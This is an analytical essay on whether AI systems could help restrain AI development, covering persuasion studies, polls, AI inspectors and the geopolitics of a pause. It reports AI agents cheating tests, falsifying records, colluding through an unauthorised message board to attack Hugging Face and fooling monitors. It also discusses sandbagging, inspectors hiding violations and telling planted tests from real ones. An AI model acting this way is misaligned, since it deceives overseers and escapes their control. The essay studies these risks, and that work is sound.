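The model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them until the researchers told it to be accurate. In a further experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to promote it, and only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false. The figure was 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. But after immediate corrections, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

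GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory even when told to be accurate, by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. The same could easily happen with AI risk. A campaign for restraint could list every AI incident of 2026 without mentioning how many agents had worked without one, and its opponents could list every failed prediction of disaster. Fact-checkers who checked each item would find no errors in either list.

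After an AI incident, people will want explanations before the facts are in. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied a similar situation in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking to an AI system lowered people's belief in the conspiracy theory they held by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when there was little evidence to cite, the model more often stressed what was still unknown and asked people what would change their minds. When follow-up surveys one to two months later asked about other conspiracy theories, the results were mixed.

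### Messages about AI risk

Studies of how people respond to warnings about AI have mostly used written messages and focus groups, not AI persuaders. In these studies, extinction was a poor message to open with. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

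A real incident can make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which the researchers had planned to start with people's everyday worries about AI and move on to catastrophic risks. They found that they also needed an actual case of harm. The Hugging Face attack served this purpose, although it also reminded participants of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Warnings about extinction do not seem to reduce other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

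Given these findings, an AI told to mobilise as many people as possible behind a campaign for restraint would talk about jobs and children and hardly mention loss of control, which is the main reason for restraint. The people it persuaded might be satisfied with retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots, neither of which slows the training of AI models.

AI systems might instead make the remote risk easier to imagine. *The As-If Machine* (2026) presents a tool that people use to write a story with an AI system about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The paper warns that a vivid personal story can distract from the political question, since accounts of individual cases may not change attitudes to the wider system. It also acknowledges that taking part in the writing reduces the danger of manipulation but does not remove it.

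### Opinion, salience and policy

Public opinion doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to restraint in the United States, so persuasion would matter less there than if it were. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

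Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) had already reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. But a majority of Americans have favoured a slower pace for at least three years, and no binding limit on AI development has followed.

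One reason may be salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. A representative can safely ignore 64,000 constituents who want slower AI if only 500 of them would change their vote over it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours a slowdown, thinks AI was not among the top three issues in the November 2026 midterm elections, but was perhaps the fourth or fifth.

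Another reason is that people can want slower AI development without agreeing on a policy. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, but they disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while support for binding oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's wording. Even a policy that most voters and legislators support can fail to become law, for instance if a president vetoes it.

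The persuasion experiments measured opinion and provide little evidence about salience or policy. An AI persuader may move someone from 70 to 80 on a scale of agreement without changing what she will do about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems also had a smaller lead over human persuaders among people who already leaned towards the proposal. On the pace of AI, that would be most Americans. AI labour might be more useful for turning general worry into specific demands, for example by explaining to a voter what a bill would require of AI companies and what its critics say. Officials may need such help more than voters do, but the experiments described here did not test it on officials.

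Events may matter more than any message. Wiblin thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He advises people to draft good legislation now, before another shock creates sudden demand for it. AI systems could help draft that legislation and explain the next incident while people are still paying attention.

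### Opponents, owners and wary audiences

Opponents of restraint can use the same tools. If both sides have equally persuasive AI systems, the side that reaches more people has the advantage, and AI companies that oppose limits can afford to reach a great many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. Requiring accuracy would constrain both sides somewhat, but much of the dispute is about forecasts that nobody can check yet.

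AI developers also own the systems that would be used to inform or persuade people about AI risk. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer has a commercial reason to make its assistant sound reassuring about AI risk. It might also gain from making the assistant sound alarming, if it wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Individual users would struggle to notice a slight slant spread over millions of conversations. Independent testers could look for it by asking models from several companies the same questions about AI risk.

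Knowing that they are talking to an AI system doesn't seem to be enough to make people discount what it says about AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that it was AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label told them little. Also showing them the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

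*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade, and may select facts for that purpose, reduced the models' effect on participants' attitudes by 48%.

Using AI may hurt a campaign for restraint more than it hurts other campaigns. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in Britain and the United States who saw more risk in AI reacted more negatively to campaigns that used it. These people are also the most likely to support restraint.

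Hiding the persuasion might avoid such reactions for a while, but discovery could do serious damage. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Restraint also depends on people believing regulators' warnings and, perhaps, the verdicts of AI auditors. If advocates of restraint had secretly used AI systems to steer public opinion, opponents could reasonably ask what else they were hiding. Covert persuasion by AI systems is also one of the dangers that restraint is supposed to prevent.

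### Disclosure and evidence on both sides

An honest campaign can disclose its purpose and accept a smaller effect. The 6.3-point shift that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is not trivial, and Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. However, neither study tested whether a warning makes people dismiss an AI system that is meant to give a balanced account.

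European Union law requires the less useful kind of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, which is what the ineffective label told them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the law should also require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions. They add that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because operators could lie.

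Carlsmith proposes AI tools that detect and block attempted manipulation. Such a tool might alert a user that a chatbot had given her eleven arguments for a pause and none against. It would have to examine the whole conversation, because a case made entirely of true statements can still mislead.

A public information service could present the evidence on both sides. It might publish its instructions, cite a source for every claim, and invite opponents of restraint to write or correct the case against it. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with different opinions can endorse, could help officials look for rules acceptable to both supporters and critics of slower AI development. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls is one way to check whether the service slants its users' views.

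Balance is hard to judge, though. A service that gave a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one would mislead people too. A balanced service would also have to attract users. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that only about 21% of Americans used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the 2026 elections. Some users might also find the case against restraint more convincing. If the sponsor changed the service's instructions whenever this happened, it would be persuading people rather than informing them.

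## Whether AI systems can be trusted with this work, and when

An AI system that forecasts, mediates, audits or informs the public is useful only if it does the work competently and honestly. It must also be available before the danger it is meant to reduce arises, and weak enough that using it does not create the same danger.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, where systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research, risk evaluation and restraint but have no realistic way to disempower humanity. The upper limit of this range depends partly on human defences. If a system could take over only by spreading to thousands of poorly guarded servers, securing those servers would prevent a takeover. AI labour can help with such defences and so widen the sweet spot.

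If the world can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for using it when AI systems can do much of the work but could not yet take over. Suppose governments can maintain a pause for one year, and 1,000 people work on verification. A pause today would produce 1,000 person-years of work. If governments wait until AI systems can do nine times as much as those people, the same pause would produce the equivalent of 10,000 person-years. If they wait too long, they would be relying on systems that could take over.

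Carlsmith does not find this argument decisive, because pausing early may not use up the capacity to pause later. An early pause could make a later one easier by giving governments practice in coordinating and a reason to build the necessary institutions. People who race ahead and promise to stop at the last moment also give others reason to doubt that they will. Stopping at the sweet spot is also more dangerous than stopping earlier, because the systems there are closer to being able to take over and could rapidly advance AI research if somebody used them for it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that each year of waiting may become riskier as AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons, which is another reason to pause early.

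The sweet spot may not exist, because systems that could greatly improve restraint might already be able to disempower humanity, whatever the defences. Or it could be too short to use. If it covered two generations of models and a new generation appeared every two months, it would last four months, and few governments could negotiate a treaty in that time. People might also fail to get useful work out of systems capable of it, or fail to notice that they have reached the sweet spot.

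A pause that stops AI systems from improving also stops AI inspectors and researchers from improving, so the safety loop stalls. The rules would have to leave enough computing power for the AI labour that the pause depends on.

Carlsmith adds that different kinds of work may have different sweet spots, and raises the possibility that AI systems might be able to help with coordination before they can do alignment research. If so, AI mediators and inspectors could help to arrange a pause, and later systems could use the pause for research.

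### Work that people cannot judge

One of Carlsmith's three core objections to relying on AI for safety work is that people may be unable to tell good work from bad. If so, they could not train even a capable system to do the work well.

How serious this is depends on the task. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that people can score with a number, work they can check by experiment or mathematics, and work they can assess only by thinking about it. He puts philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate in the last group, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. He is less worried about AI labour in forecasting, cybersecurity and chip monitoring than in the more conceptual parts of alignment research. But restraint includes tasks of every kind:

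| Task | How people could check the result |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a model's score on next month's hacking test | Wait for the score |
| Designing a network tap | Attack the device, or prove that the design meets its specification |
| Finding a banned algorithm in a file | Read the file |
| Estimating the risk of losing control of a new model | Mostly by argument |
| Advising a government whether a treaty makes it safer | Mostly by argument |

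*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone. Developers cannot test a model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well that evidence predicts the model's behaviour when the stakes are high. Different experts can make the same mistakes in this judgement, and a system trained on their approval will learn those mistakes.

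Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all three tests fail together 0.8% of the time. But if one AI system designed all three and gave them the same blind spot, they could fail together 20% of the time. A board that assumed the tests were independent would then underestimate the chance of all three missing a dangerous model by a factor of 25.

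Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to catch. Training a system to win approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

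Some current failures are cruder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tasks are an extreme case, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The worry is that on harder tasks, a false claim of success would look much like a true one.

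### Sabotage and conflicts of interest

A system that sought power might deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well. For example, an AI reviewer that screens a developer's code for banned research could report nearly every violation, so that its record looked excellent, but ignore the one change that would help copies of itself escape supervision.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems used to evaluate other AI systems might fail to report harmful behaviour. It recommends that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

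Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who suspects that an employee is making honest mistakes, or trying to get a good performance review, looks for different things from one who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail. A saboteur can plan for later checks as well as the immediate one, and can also withhold effort, which is known as sandbagging. If an AI inspector never finds a subtle violation, its operators may not know whether there were none, it lacked the skill to find them, or it chose not to look.

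An AI system advising on restraint would have an unusually direct conflict of interest. Restraint could limit the computing power available to AI systems, subject them to closer monitoring and postpone more capable successors. A power-seeking system would have reason to resist the limits and the monitoring. Its attitude to successors is harder to predict, because they might share its goals or might replace it and pursue different ones. It could even favour a pause. Either way, its advice on a treaty would serve its own ends. Governments are used to advisers with an interest in the outcome, but they can usually find out who pays a lobbyist, whereas they cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights.

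A system has this conflict only if it has goals of its own beyond the task. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, or strategically hiding a pursuit of power. He also doubted that useful research always requires a system with long-term goals and a broad understanding of its situation. An AI inspector that reads a few files and answers one question should need these even less.

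### Help from systems that are already dangerous

An AI system capable enough to help a great deal might already be capable enough to take over. This objection matters more for some jobs than for others. A mediator that speaks privately with two heads of government could manipulate them, whereas a forecaster that can only read documents and return a number has few ways to do harm directly.

The risk of trusting an AI system is clearest in enforcement. To shut down illegal data centres by cyberattack, the system would have to be able, and allowed, to break into well-defended computers. It could use the same skill against its operators' computers, or choose not to attack a data centre that was running copies of itself. Carlsmith expects the dangerous options open to an AI system to vary greatly between uses.

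John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's earlier essay, complained that these three objections describe how people argue about AI more than how future AI systems will fail. Carlsmith accepted that his essay risked being too tied to the existing debate. Events in 2026 give Wentworth's complaint some support.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the July attack on Hugging Face. The two research organisations, which study the risks of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own isolated environment, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking ability. About 700 of them joined the attack. The aim they stated most often in their reasoning was to learn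 how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate. More than 7% of the transcripts contained records deliberately falsified by an agent, although the falsifications the investigators saw were all trial runs and easy to notice. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The inquiry covered one week and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

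The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

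So far, the evidence points more to cheating and overreach than to a hidden pursuit of power. That pattern does not fit neatly into Carlsmith's three objections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did more than hand in bad work, but they apparently did not need a long-term plan to break into a real company. An AI inspector that could not complete a check might likewise invent the result, or enter a computer that the treaty did not allow it to open. The state that owned the computer would probably call the intrusion espionage, whatever the inspector's motive.

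### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers look for such behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers or acts. METR found that the most advanced models relied on notes in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring those notes was likely to work. The monitoring systems companies used had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool them.

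Later models may be harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

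A model can therefore behave better while being harder to check. A company might accept that in its own products, but rival states would have more trouble accepting it in an AI inspector they shared, because neither would assume the inspector was behaving well without being able to check.

The trend may also continue. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect of Astra's new architecture on Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

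### An inspector with narrow access and four answers

The AI auditor that Rowstron designed reads only the prover's files and can answer a question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". These limits remove much of the danger from the auditor itself, because it cannot argue with an official or send out a stolen file, and it has no authority to shut anything down.

Limiting an AI inspector to a fixed set of answers does not make its answers correct. If the question is whether a training run complied with the treaty, one incorrect "true" is enough to hide a violation. The limits on access also have to work in practice. The agents in July found a way to communicate even though they were in separate environments. A red team would need to test an inspector's isolation as thoroughly as its judgement, preferably using AI systems at least as capable as the inspector.

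It is easier to check an AI inspector's report of a violation than its report that there are none. Carlsmith gives the example of asking an untrusted system for the prime factors of a number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so it does not matter who found them. If an inspector reports a banned algorithm in a particular file, a human reviewer with permission to read that file can check whether the algorithm is there. But if it reports that 10,000 files contain nothing forbidden, someone would have to read all of them to be sure.

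The verifier could test an inspector's clearances by having the two sides plant violations among the prover's files. Suppose an honest inspector catches 95% of violations, and a dishonest one finds just as many but hides a fifth of those it finds. With 50 planted violations, the honest inspector would fail to report two or three and the dishonest one about 12, a difference that would be hard to overlook.

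This works only if the inspector cannot tell planted violations from real ones, because a model that recognises a test can report every violation in it and conceal real ones elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a human reviewer to check. A violation written by a testing team might therefore stand out from one written by a developer's own engineers or AI systems. An inspector might also recognise code written by another copy of itself. Real violations from past cases would make the test more convincing.

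Readable reasoning would help expose an AI inspector that passed its tests for the wrong reasons. Rowstron's auditor records its reasoning in a private file for the prover, but the record is less useful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. If two states can't follow a more capable model's reasoning, they might do better to choose an older model whose reasoning they can follow. The older model would miss more violations, but the states could measure how many.

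### Which abilities are arriving first

Even a trustworthy AI inspector would be of limited use if it became available only after AI systems had taken over AI research. Carlsmith calls this problem "uneven capability arrival".

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate its own work, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure is therefore a rough guide to one company's progress, but the increase over six months is large.

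Nobody seems to publish a comparable figure for negotiation, inspection or policy work, such as the share of an arms control inspection that an AI system could lead. Forecasting comes closest to having a good measure, since the best systems now match very good human forecasters on short-term questions. Elsewhere the evidence consists of separate experiments, such as Rowstron's 21 audits or the dispute over a basketball jersey. It is hard to tell from these how fast the abilities are improving, or whether restraint is falling behind. A government could commission a measure, for instance by giving AI systems and experienced inspectors the same simulated inspection every six months.

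There are reasons to expect capabilities research to stay ahead of alignment research. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that developers can measure progress in capabilities by objective results such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Developers who fail to make a model more capable can also try again, which may not be possible after an alignment failure. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

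Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. Developers who want to automate other kinds of work also need to tell whether an AI system has done it well, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems. This should help more with tasks such as code review, for which companies already buy AI tools, than with treaty inspection, which has few customers. Carlsmith also expects automated labour to be harder to apply to restraint than to technical research, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions.

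Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A state that waited for AI inspectors to become reliable before designing the buildings, rules and staffing around them could spend much of the sweet spot planning.

### The view that people must make progress first

Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people need to solve alignment before they can use AI systems safely and effectively. They call the opposite plan an "ordering error" because it relies on unaligned systems to solve alignment without explaining how they would do it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and want people of enhanced intelligence to do the work during a long halt.

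Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the institute, doubts that people who follow AI safety could judge between arguments from AI systems whose minds are alien and which may be lying. For years, these people have been unable to agree whether he or the researcher Paul Christiano is right about alignment, although both are human and, in Yudkowsky's view, honest. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously.

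Carlsmith replies that AI systems can start with research that people can check by experiment or proof, and that some of this research will improve the methods for checking harder work. He also argues that making a system that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder than making a safe superintelligence, and probably much easier. If people can make a safe superintelligence on their own, they can make this system first and use its help. He therefore thinks that anyone who would refuse AI labour from the start bears a heavy burden of proof.

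Carlsmith expects the alternative, biological enhancement of human intelligence, to take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced people would need to do the research, and he doubts that a halt would last that long. Enhanced people might also seek power. But he agrees with the critics about systems that are actively scheming. He writes that trying to get safe work from them "should scare us", and that the first response should be to look for another plan, such as restraint.

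His reply is stronger for some of the ways AI could help to restrain AI development than for alignment research. Engineers can attack and measure a network tap that an AI system helped to design, and an AI inspector that reports a banned algorithm can point to the file. Scher, who works at the institute whose leaders favour a halt, includes AI-assisted code review in his list of ways to verify one. But the critics' objection still applies fully to an AI system that designs the treaty or decides when to launch an attack, because people would have to trust judgement that they could not check.

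### Complacency and cover for racing

Talk of AI help could weaken restraint on AI development even if the help never arrives. A company might tell a legislature that limits on training runs are unnecessary because AI systems will soon be able to monitor the next generation. Carlsmith accepts that the idea could give an excuse to people who want to continue dangerous development. He proposes judging the idea on its merits and finding other ways to prevent its misuse.

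A legislature could ask an AI company to name the AI capability at which it will stop development, the AI system that will do the monitoring and the test that system must pass first. The legislature could then hold the company to its answer. If the company could not answer, the legislature would have little reason to treat future AI monitoring as a substitute for limits today.

People inside a company could sincerely expect AI systems to solve the problem later, and so may neglect work that only people can do now, such as building trusted facilities and deciding what a treaty should forbid. Carlsmith wants detailed plans for handing work over to AI systems, including what people will still do. He also worries a little that relying on AI systems could weaken people's understanding of what is going on, even if the systems behave broadly as intended. A regulator that had used an AI reviewer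 for five years might have nobody left who could tell when the reviewer was wrong.

Some developers do not claim to have solved the problem. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

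## What commercial and geopolitical pressure leaves for AI systems to do

Even a trustworthy AI system can restrain AI development only if people want restraint. In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith calls restraint "an especially political problem" compared with alignment research, because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. A laboratory can put 10,000 copies of a model to work on a technical question, but using that many as diplomats cannot make a president sign a treaty. He considers political will the main bottleneck, though he thinks AI labour could change which kinds of restraint are realistic.

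### Sorting the obstacles

Whether Carlsmith's concession is fatal depends on what is holding people back:

| Obstacle | What AI labour could do about it |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Forecast what a model will be able to do, or estimate how far behind a rival is |
| Bargaining costs | Search for terms, draft text and find loopholes in days instead of months |
| Promises that nobody can verify | Help to build monitoring devices and read records |
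| Conflicting interests | Find trades, where there are any that both sides prefer |
| Disbelief in the risk | Explain the evidence to people willing to look at it |
| The wish to win | Very little |

AI labour helps most when people would accept restraint but lack facts, time or assurance. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether this is the case. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do may mean it, or it may want to win and be using its rivals as an excuse. If inspectors could confirm that the rivals had slowed down, the company would have to slow down too or give another reason for continuing.

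Carlsmith points out that a government could want restraint even if it is unconvinced by the risk of losing control of AI. It might fear that a rival will use AI to gain military supremacy, or that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons. An AI negotiator could look for terms that address those fears, but a government that expects to gain military supremacy itself has less reason to accept them.

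### Company policies that depend on rivals

Two company policies show how competition weakens each company's caution. In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) says in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

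Suppose a third company releases a powerful hacking model without safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, and if Anthropic has no significant lead, it is not committed to pausing. All three companies may now be taking greater risks, though none has broken a promise.

An AI auditor could help if OpenAI wrongly suspected a rival of cutting corners. If the suspicion was correct, the auditor would only confirm that OpenAI had grounds to relax its own requirements. Anthropic could use better forecasts to judge whether it had a significant lead, but it would often find that it did not if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

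Both companies have held back in 2026 despite these policies, but for weeks rather than the year or more that difficult safety research might need. Rodriguez explains that longer pauses are unattractive because every week that a company waits, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers.

Automated research increases how far a company falls behind when it pauses. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI systems could do all of its research and made four months of progress in each calendar month, a six-week pause would put the company six months behind. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. AI labour could make an agreement easier to verify, but it could also set a company back further if it slows down alone.

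The revenue at stake is growing quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it near $70 billion in late September. If both figures are right, annualised revenue grew by about $5 billion a month on average. A pause in training would not affect sales of existing models, but it could slow that growth.

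Restraining AI development also takes computing power, because AI code reviewers, cryptographic proofs and automated safety research all run on chips that could earn money elsewhere. As a rough illustration, if a company earned $70 billion a year from chips that were always busy, setting aside 2% of them for this work would cost it $1.4 billion a year in sales. A cap on training would free some chips, but companies would still earn more by using them to serve customers than to check compliance.

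### The antitrust problem

Companies could avoid falling behind by slowing down together, but competition law makes this risky. An agreement among rivals to produce less is a classic offence, since it usually raises prices and leaves customers with less choice. A joint promise to delay new models could look much the same to a regulator, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause, joint safety testing and sharing incident reports among the useful ways developers could cooperate. He identifies restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information as possible antitrust concerns. Companies may avoid cooperating because they fear an investigation, even if a court would eventually find in their favour. In 2024 Anthropic asked American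 regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

An AI auditor could ease the concern about sensitive information, because each company would learn only whether the others had complied. But the companies would still have agreed to restrict output. An AI mediator that collected rivals' private plans and recommended a common delay might make matters worse, because a regulator might see it as the organiser of a cartel.

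People could remove this obstacle fairly easily if they wanted to. Felstead proposes guidance from regulators and legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. AI systems could help draft either, but only legislators and regulators can give companies legal protection. A government could also impose a limit itself, so companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

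### Washington's wish to stay ahead

The American government has some concern about safety but strongly wants to win. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful oversight, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After the summit he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

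AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the security argument for this position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a pause would endanger the United States. AI systems could help to test part of this claim, for instance by estimating how much a three-month delay would weaken American cyber defences. The estimate might sway an official who wants the lead for defence, but probably not one who wants it for its own sake.

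Carlsmith takes the fear of losing a lead seriously and thinks discussions of AI safety have often been too reluctant to do so. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but authoritarian countries might catch up while democracies held back, and could gain lasting military and economic dominance.

How much the United States would lose by pausing alone depends on how quickly China could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take about six months. Another rough estimate, from 2026, is 10 to 14 months, partly because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. By either estimate, the United States could pause for three months and stay ahead, but a year-long pause could use up its whole lead. Better intelligence and AI forecasts could narrow the range and help Washington judge how long it could pause without losing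 its lead.

For now, the United States is trying to extend its lead. In November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion article, describes an American-led group called Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories want to secure the supply chain for AI and depend less on China. The signatories include Japan and South Korea, which supply chip-making equipment and memory. Any limit on AI development that relied on controlling compute would need these countries' help, but the group's purpose is to strengthen one side in the race.

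### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September, the two governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except for the American use of "super intelligence". Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round that month and were due to hold the next round on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

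Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

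Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

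AI labour could contribute little to an agreement this vague. An AI system could draft definitions of "major military operation", but the governments would have to choose one. Even then, an inspector might see from a computer log that an officer had approved a strike, but not whether the officer had thought about it or simply accepted the machine's recommendation. None of these understandings limits the development of more capable AI either.

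In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next use their AI talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two countries agreed on common safety tests, AI systems could help to write the tests, run them in both countries and compare the results.

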